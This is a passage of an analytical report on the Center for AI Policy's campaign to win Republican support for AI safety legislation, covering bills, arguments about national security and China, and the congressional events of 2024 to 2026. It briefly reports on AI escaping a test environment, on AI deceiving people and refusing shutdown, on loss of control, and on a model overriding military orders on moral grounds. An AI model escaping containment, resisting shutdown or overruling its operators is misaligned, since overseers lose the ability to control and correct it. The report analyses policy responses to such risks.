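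Green-Lowe also gave different audiences different reasons to like the bill. When CAIP released it, he said, "We're not trying to stop AI progress". He told forum readers who wanted a moratorium that the bill would have the government start collecting data on chips and data centers and hiring analysts, so that it could impose a pause quickly if it ever decided to. Both statements can be true, and he told the same readers that CAIP wasn't advocating a pause, but a Republican aide who read the forum might have found the press release less reassuring.

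### National security

In March 2025 the White House was collecting ideas for Trump's AI Action Plan. Green-Lowe found that Republican aides were waiting for the administration's official position before settling on their own, so the plan mattered to CAIP's work in Congress too.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) by agreeing with the White House that good policies could make the United States the leader in AI. It then warned that current systems were insecure, and that terrorists and criminals could use them to plan cyberattacks and design bioweapons. It said AI would probably soon direct most American weapons, the energy grid and communications, so even a moderate failure could be disastrous. CAIP's top request was third-party national security audits of advanced AI, which would let security agencies verify that the country's leading systems were safe.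 It also asked for more agents to enforce export controls on chips, more research into how AI systems reach their answers, and protection for civilians against drones.

Green-Lowe wanted the audits to be compulsory, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025). The audits, whose name suited the new administration, were much the same as those he put in the bill a month later.

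The Long-Term Future Fund's manager complained that CAIP blurred the line between unreliable AI and AI that turns on people. One sentence of the submission does group incorrect answers with deception and refusal to shut down. But although CAIP put security threats first, it also openly raised the stranger possibility of AI turning on people. A few lines after that sentence, it quoted a former OpenAI researcher on the possibility of a "robot rebellion" and warned that a total loss of control could kill millions.

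Three months earlier, CAIP had found senators who supported at least part of what it wanted. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and the independent Angus King introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act in December 2024. The bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would create a review office inside the Department of Commerce. Developers of the largest models would test them to see whether they could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks. The office would have 90 days to review a model and could forbid its release.

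In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), a Center for AI Policy statement, Green-Lowe said the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He liked its presumption that models would be approved, which he called business-friendly, and its penalties, which included fines of up to $1 million a day and possible jail terms. He admitted that the bill had come too late to pass in that Congress. Romney was also about to leave the Senate.

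By the following spring Green-Lowe was more critical. He complained that the bill did nothing about misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) or the danger that AI could upset the global balance of power. He was right about misalignment. The bill forbade the office to require tests for anything outside its list of weapons and cyber risks. Misalignment could come up only in a study, done every two years, of "unforeseen challenges and new risks".

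The bill gives only partial support to each side of the argument about Republican-friendliness. Two Republican senators were willing to let a federal office block a release, so the permit in CAIP's bill wasn't unthinkable. But they accepted this power within an existing department, for dangers that fit an existing idea of national security. CAIP got a version of its remedy through the security argument, but the bill didn't cover the risk that most distinguished CAIP's cause.

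It had worked on a smaller scale that September, when the House science committee approved nine AI bills by bipartisan voice votes. One, by Colorado Democrat Yadira Caraveo, dealt with screening orders for synthetic DNA. In *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024), the Center for AI Policy called it the Nucleic Acid Screening for Biosecurity Act and strongly endorsed it, because terrorists might otherwise buy AI-designed DNA. Green-Lowe said the bill would have provided $5 million to develop ways for laboratories to check their customers. He thought it "pretty insane" that no other organization was listed as an endorser.

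The screening standards would have been voluntary, though CAIP hoped self-interest and pressure from federal grantmakers would persuade most laboratories to follow them. When a Democrat and a Republican reintroduced the bill in 2025, the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promoted it as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation", a phrase that would not help CAIP sell its main bill.

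But some Republicans would accept binding rules where the danger was specific enough. Tom Cotton of Arkansas later joined the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in proposing mandatory screening, Rocco reported in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*.

### Competition with China

In Washington, the most common objection to AI rules was that they would help China. In *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), the Center for AI Policy complained that people used the line "We can't lose to China" as a "conversation-ending trump card". It disputed the assumption that every gain in safety must reduce the United States' lead.

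Green-Lowe argued that his bill would even widen America's lead over China. He believed that much of China's progress came from reverse engineering and following American work. The bill would require the largest data centers to meet minimum security standards and verify their customers' identities, so less technology would leak. Audits might slow American companies a little, but he thought losing access to leaked technology would slow China more.

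The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had been preparing this argument since the summer of 2024. After North Korean hackers stole military data, CAIP's *Cybersecurity Is Critical to Preserve American Leadership in AI* (2024) called for more vigilance against spies and criminals. Two weeks later, an attorney who had just attended the hacking conference DEFCON wrote CAIP's *You Can’t Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Cybersecurity* (2024). The attorney had learned at the conference that a standard key opens the entry pad on some office buildings. A sequel argued that even perfect security would not be enough, because winning an arms race also requires AI that does what its owners want.

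The argument is weak because it supports only the security rules. A senator who cares only about beating China could vote for guarded data centers and customer checks, leave out the audits, and expect an even bigger lead. To defend the audits, Green-Lowe needed to show that racing ahead without them was not worth the risk.

He started by denying that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by breaking faith with the other. If either country builds a misaligned superintelligence, it will pursue its own goals and both countries will lose. He then compared three propositions:

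- **A:** China is rational enough to see this and avoids building such a system, in which case it is in America's interest to be careful too.
- **B:** A country that races recklessly toward superintelligence nevertheless gets an AI that shares its makers' values.
- **C:** China is so close behind that if America waits three extra weeks to test a model fully, China will overtake it.

Green-Lowe thought the moderate chance of A outweighed the very small chance that B and C were both true. He gave no figures, but if, for example, B and C each had a one-in-five chance and were independent, both would be true one time in 25. Racing helps only in that case. If B is false, the winner is harmed along with everyone else, and if C is false, America can spare the three weeks.

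People who expect advanced AI to be obedient by default will think B is likely, and then only C stands in the way of racing. C depends on the length of the delay, because China is more likely to catch up during a longer one. Green-Lowe put testing at three weeks, but the 2024 bill gave officials 60 days to decide on an application, and the Romney bill allowed 90 days for a review.

The gain from waiting is uncertain too. Green-Lowe said his policies couldn't guarantee safety and, in the near term, would mostly catch accidental or half-baked releases. The argument also applies only to superintelligence. A less capable system could give China a military or commercial advantage without threatening humanity, and a senator may well find that easier to imagine than superintelligence.

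One of Green-Lowe's readers worried that even if companies stayed in the United States, new investment might go to countries with lighter rules. SoftBank could invest its billions elsewhere, and Microsoft could build its next data center abroad. Another reader replied that a company could escape American law only by giving up its American customers, and that no important company would do so. The first reader accepted that the companies would stay but thought they might still lose ground to foreign rivals. If American cloud companies found it too hard to train frontier models, they might offer models from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead.

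Green-Lowe replied that slightly inconveniencing American strategy is very different from losing a war with China. He was willing to give up "a little bit of American influence" to avoid a large risk that civilization would collapse. He added that anyone who really wanted to maximize that influence could reform visas, stabilize tariffs or fund the officials who chase chip smugglers. He suspected that most of the concern was theater by companies that didn't want rules.

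How much investment would move elsewhere depends partly on cost. Green-Lowe estimated that a strict version of CAIP's policies would cost the industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, and the government $60 million. Elsewhere he compared $1 million for an audit with $1 billion for the computing power to train a model. The two estimates don't fit together very well, because if ten companies shared the industry's cost, each would pay $100 million a year, and audits would be a small part of that. An expense of that size would probably not drive any company out of the country, but it could matter to an investor choosing between two sites.

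His reply is reasonable if the risk of catastrophe is as large as he believed. But it is a weaker appeal to Republicans than his first argument, because he had promised a wider lead and was now asking for a small sacrifice. An official who took Trump's goal of AI dominance literally would not want to give up any influence.

### Child safety

Child safety was a minor theme. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) index *AI safety policy solutions and thought leadership* lists a few pieces on young people or related subjects, all unsigned and from the fall of 2024. One was about a lawsuit against TikTok over a 10-year-old girl who accidentally hanged herself while copying a "Blackout Challenge" from her video feed. CAIP presented the case as a sign of AI's growing power. In another piece, CAIP considered whether AI companions were harming people's health and social lives, and called the evidence unsettled.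 CAIP also produced a report on AI in education, with a briefing for Congress.

Nothing in the index suggests that CAIP wrote any of these specifically for Republicans. Green-Lowe relied far less than Miller did on arguments about family concerns, and far more on arguments about terrorists and China.

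## Whether the approach won Republican support

In May 2025, Green-Lowe thought Congress was taking CAIP seriously. He said the Republican staffers he met "weren't hostile" to reducing catastrophic risk, even after Trump returned to office. They were waiting for the administration's official position, which he expected that July. But he said binding rules of any kind for American developers were at the very edge of what Congress would discuss. CAIP urged congressional offices to pass its bill immediately, but it had little hope that they would and mainly prepared for a crisis.

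### CAIP's results

In less than two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories. Green-Lowe admitted that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because humoring people is easier than offending them. He thought CAIP had gone far beyond that, since legislative directors and committee lawyers met with it repeatedly and sought its advice. He didn't say how many of the meetings were with Republicans.

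Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills. Green-Lowe's examples were changes that gave a safety office more power or kept its officials financially independent. He described the members as senior and influential but wouldn't name them, because that would break Washington custom. That is a good reason, but outsiders can't check the edits or find out which party the offices belonged to. None of the three bills passed. CAIP also submitted 15 proposals for the annual defense and spending bills, several at the invitation of congressional offices, and was still pursuing them when its money ran out.

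The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) endorsed about a dozen bills and listed seven whose sponsors had published its support. Six of those seven had Republican sponsors, including Senators Shelley Moore Capito and Thom Tillis, so some Republican offices were willing to be publicly associated with CAIP.

That doesn't mean CAIP had changed their minds, since some of the bills required very little of companies. One, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set up a federal center to research and evaluate AI safety. CAIP endorsed it, as did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Because the largest developers liked the bill, Republican support for it didn't show whether Republicans would regulate them. It passed committee in September 2024 and got no further, although CAIP organized a letter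 from 12 groups that November, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* (2024). The House science committee approved another Obernolte bill for a federal AI center in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act is the closest match to Green-Lowe's advice about pet issues. Sen. Coons's office (2025) quoted Green-Lowe supporting the bill, and its co-sponsors included the Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists only one action on it, its referral to committee on May 15, 2025, the day Grassley introduced it. Only one of that committee's 23 members had co-sponsored the bill.

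In October 2024 the Center for AI Policy (2024) also endorsed two candidates who had answered its questionnaire: Caroline Gleich, a Democrat running for the Senate in Utah, and Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey. Kean had written that Congress should help set minimum cybersecurity protections for companies, perhaps including regular security audits, because of Chinese theft.

Kean kept his seat, and that December he wrote to the heads of major AI companies to ask how they were keeping their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe said the letter echoed some of the language in CAIP's survey. *Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats* (2024), from Kean's office, doesn't mention CAIP. It cites a Google employee accused of leaking secrets to Chinese companies, a hacker who got into OpenAI's systems, and Chinese firms' use of Meta's open models.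 Kean was already worried about Chinese theft when he filled in the survey, so he might have written a similar letter without it. He was also asking for information and oversight, which is much less than requiring a permit.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced either version of CAIP's model bill. In his appeal for funds, Green-Lowe asked why CAIP hadn't at least found some powerful sponsors, and answered that Congress moves on its own schedule. He would surely have named a sponsor if he had one. CAIP could point to plenty of access and a few committee votes, but it had not gotten a law passed.

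### Congress's two AI reports

By the end of 2024 Congress had produced two bipartisan reports on AI. The Senate's was the "roadmap" that Green-Lowe had attacked in South Dakota. The senators behind it held nine forums, and existential risk came up in at most part of the last two, according to thezvi's *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*. The House report came from a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Rep. Jeffries's office presented it as a guide to advancing American leadership in AI responsibly, in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).

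The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) called the House report a "landmark" on the day it came out. Three weeks later, in January 2025, Green-Lowe published an op-ed in The Hill saying Congress had "dropped the ball". CAIP pointed out that the report used the word "catastrophic" once in 273 pages, in a footnote. Green-Lowe later said that "existential" and "alignment" appeared in the two reports only in a pair of footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence.

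Counting words is a crude test, and Green-Lowe acknowledged that the reports did aim to keep terrorists and rogue states from using AI to develop weapons. But his complaint is also evidence against his strategy. Members of both parties had studied AI for two years, and they reached agreement largely by leaving out the danger that most worried CAIP.

In *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025), published nine days after the op-ed, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) still asked the new Congress to revive the task force. In *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI*, CAIP complained that nobody had the political will to act on the reports, and suggested starting with safety preparedness, cybersecurity and whistleblower protection.

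In April 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, who had led the task force together, introduced a package of bills. Lieu's office said the package would act on many of the task force's recommendations. It would protect AI whistleblowers, give academics computing power and write the federal AI standards center into law. CAIP had endorsed earlier bills on all three. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, said a national framework also needed mandatory testing.

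### Republican positions after mid-2025

The administration set out its position in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025. The plan included some things CAIP had asked for, such as tighter enforcement of chip export controls and more research into how AI systems reach their answers. It also proposed that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks. But it didn't require audits, and its main aim was to remove obstacles for AI companies. Any Republican staffers who were waiting for the administration's permission to support binding rules didn't get it.

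By then Republicans had defied the industry once. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill, and 17 Republican governors objected. Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Blackburn, but the deal collapsed after Steve Bannon and others complained to her office. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

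The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. A lobbyist told Woolf that at about one in the morning everyone realized it didn't have enough votes. Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, then voted with the majority. The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* reported that he expected the idea to return. A senator could also vote to protect state AI laws and still oppose a federal safety law. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat who helped lead the Senate's AI caucus, told The Dispatch that he saw little Republican appetite for "any guardrails".

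The White House began to change its position on AI safety in the spring of 2026. The year before, Vice President JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". By May 2026 officials were discussing government review of new models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Platformer attributed the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to attack software that officials considered it a security risk. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) also dates the shift to the announcement of Mythos that April.

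Two weeks later, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, went further. In a letter organized by the conservative group Humans First, they asked for mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous frontier systems before deployment, and compared these systems to nuclear materials and aircraft. Their request was very close to the permit in CAIP's bill, the part that libertarians liked least. But Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes the letter on "America First" and "unelected elites", so the letter's language was nearer to Miller's than to the neutral vocabulary that Green-Lowe taught. Trump didn't grant their request. The review process the White House showed companies that summer was voluntary, and AI Now Institute noted that only the participating companies would see the details.

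In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety reports, report accidents and undergo audits by private bodies licensed by a federal center, with fines of $1 million per violation. The bill faced a difficult path because the White House was skeptical of strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

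Like the draft, CAIP's bill included private auditors, a federal office and a focus on the largest developers. But the draft had no permit requirement, and it would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling that block a "non-starter". An industry group objected to the audits.

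Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the frontier provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, explained her support by pointing to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containment and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

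The Senate briefly looked more promising. That September, Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Under the proposal described in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, whereas two years earlier Thune had wanted companies to certify themselves.

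Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In 2025, Green-Lowe complained that the pair had never turned their one-page 2023 framework into legislation.

But Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On September 29, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the negotiations had stalled and that senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election.

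On the same day, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Rep. Obernolte and Trahan responded with a joint statement, which appears in his office's *Technology*. Green-Lowe had wanted a law because he didn't trust voluntary commitments.

### Views along party lines

A few Republican sponsors can make their party look more divided over AI than it is. In June 2026, NOTUS reported on the public statements and bills of 256 members of Congress and found that nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in either party took the opposite view.

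The journalist who compiled the survey called the method subjective. She emailed every member to check her classification, and moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their staff objected. The one Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member listed as very positive. The categories also measure attitudes to AI in general, so a Republican who wants both more data centers and safety audits could count as positive. The survey therefore doesn't contradict what Green-Lowe said about staffers, but it does suggest that a lack of hostility helped less than he hoped, because many of the Republicans who replied wanted light regulation or, in Tom McClintock's words, "the less government" the better.

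Republican voters were warier. A Pew survey that CAIP quoted in 2024 found that 59% of Trump supporters and 51% of Biden supporters thought more AI in daily life was bad for society. Republican members of Congress also have fears about AI, but not all of these lead to CAIP's policies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which one Republican asked about AI pornography and another worried that a model might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from using lethal force.

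Research on state legislatures partly supports both Green-Lowe and his critics. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that early cooperation was common because neither party was identified with the issue, and sponsors could attach a bill to whichever policy area was least partisan. Green-Lowe did something similar when he asked for "national security audits". But cooperation shrank as lobbying became more organized and legislators moved from soft measures to stronger ones. Leicht similarly argues that costly policies turn into public fights. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and the survey ended before ChatGPT came out.

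### What moved Republicans

Green-Lowe was right that many Republicans would follow the administration's lead. The Democrat Seth Magaziner told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress", and the California Republican Vince Fong called the president's leadership critical. This deference also makes CAIP's 406 meetings look less valuable, since a staffer waiting for the White House can be friendly but offer little help.

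The Republicans who broke with the administration over the moratorium had several reasons. Marjorie Taylor Greene called it a violation of states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared losing a new state law that protected children. Bannon distrusted "tech bros". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that some evangelicals believe God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. CAIP had made little use of any of these arguments.

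Security incidents seem to have mattered most in 2026. Mythos came before the White House changed its position, and Houchin cited the escape from OpenAI's test environment. Hawley opened an inquiry into the same incident and sent OpenAI 16 questions. According to LaCasse, people who knew about the Senate talks told the news site Semafor that the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. By then OpenAI was also lobbying for mandatory federal rules, which made it safer for a Republican to support them.

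Other advocates were also active throughout this period. In Fortune (2026), a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI described a year of working directly with lawmakers and their staff on federal AI rules. According to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, the group Public First planned advertisements thanking Blackburn and supporting Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska.

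None of these accounts credits CAIP. It could still have had influence, since its edits were confidential and journalists tend to quote groups that still exist. The most plausible link is Obernolte, whose 2024 bill CAIP endorsed and whose 2026 bill requires outside audits. But his draft's term for the auditors, "independent verification organizations", also appears in a California law that Newsom signed in 2026, so the idea may well have come from elsewhere.

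The OpenAI escape was also a mild version of the warning shot that Green-Lowe had been waiting for. Unlike in 2023, several bills were ready, but Congress hadn't passed one by the end of September. CAIP had been largely inactive for more than a year, so its plan to be ready with a bill and a list of contacts was never properly tested.
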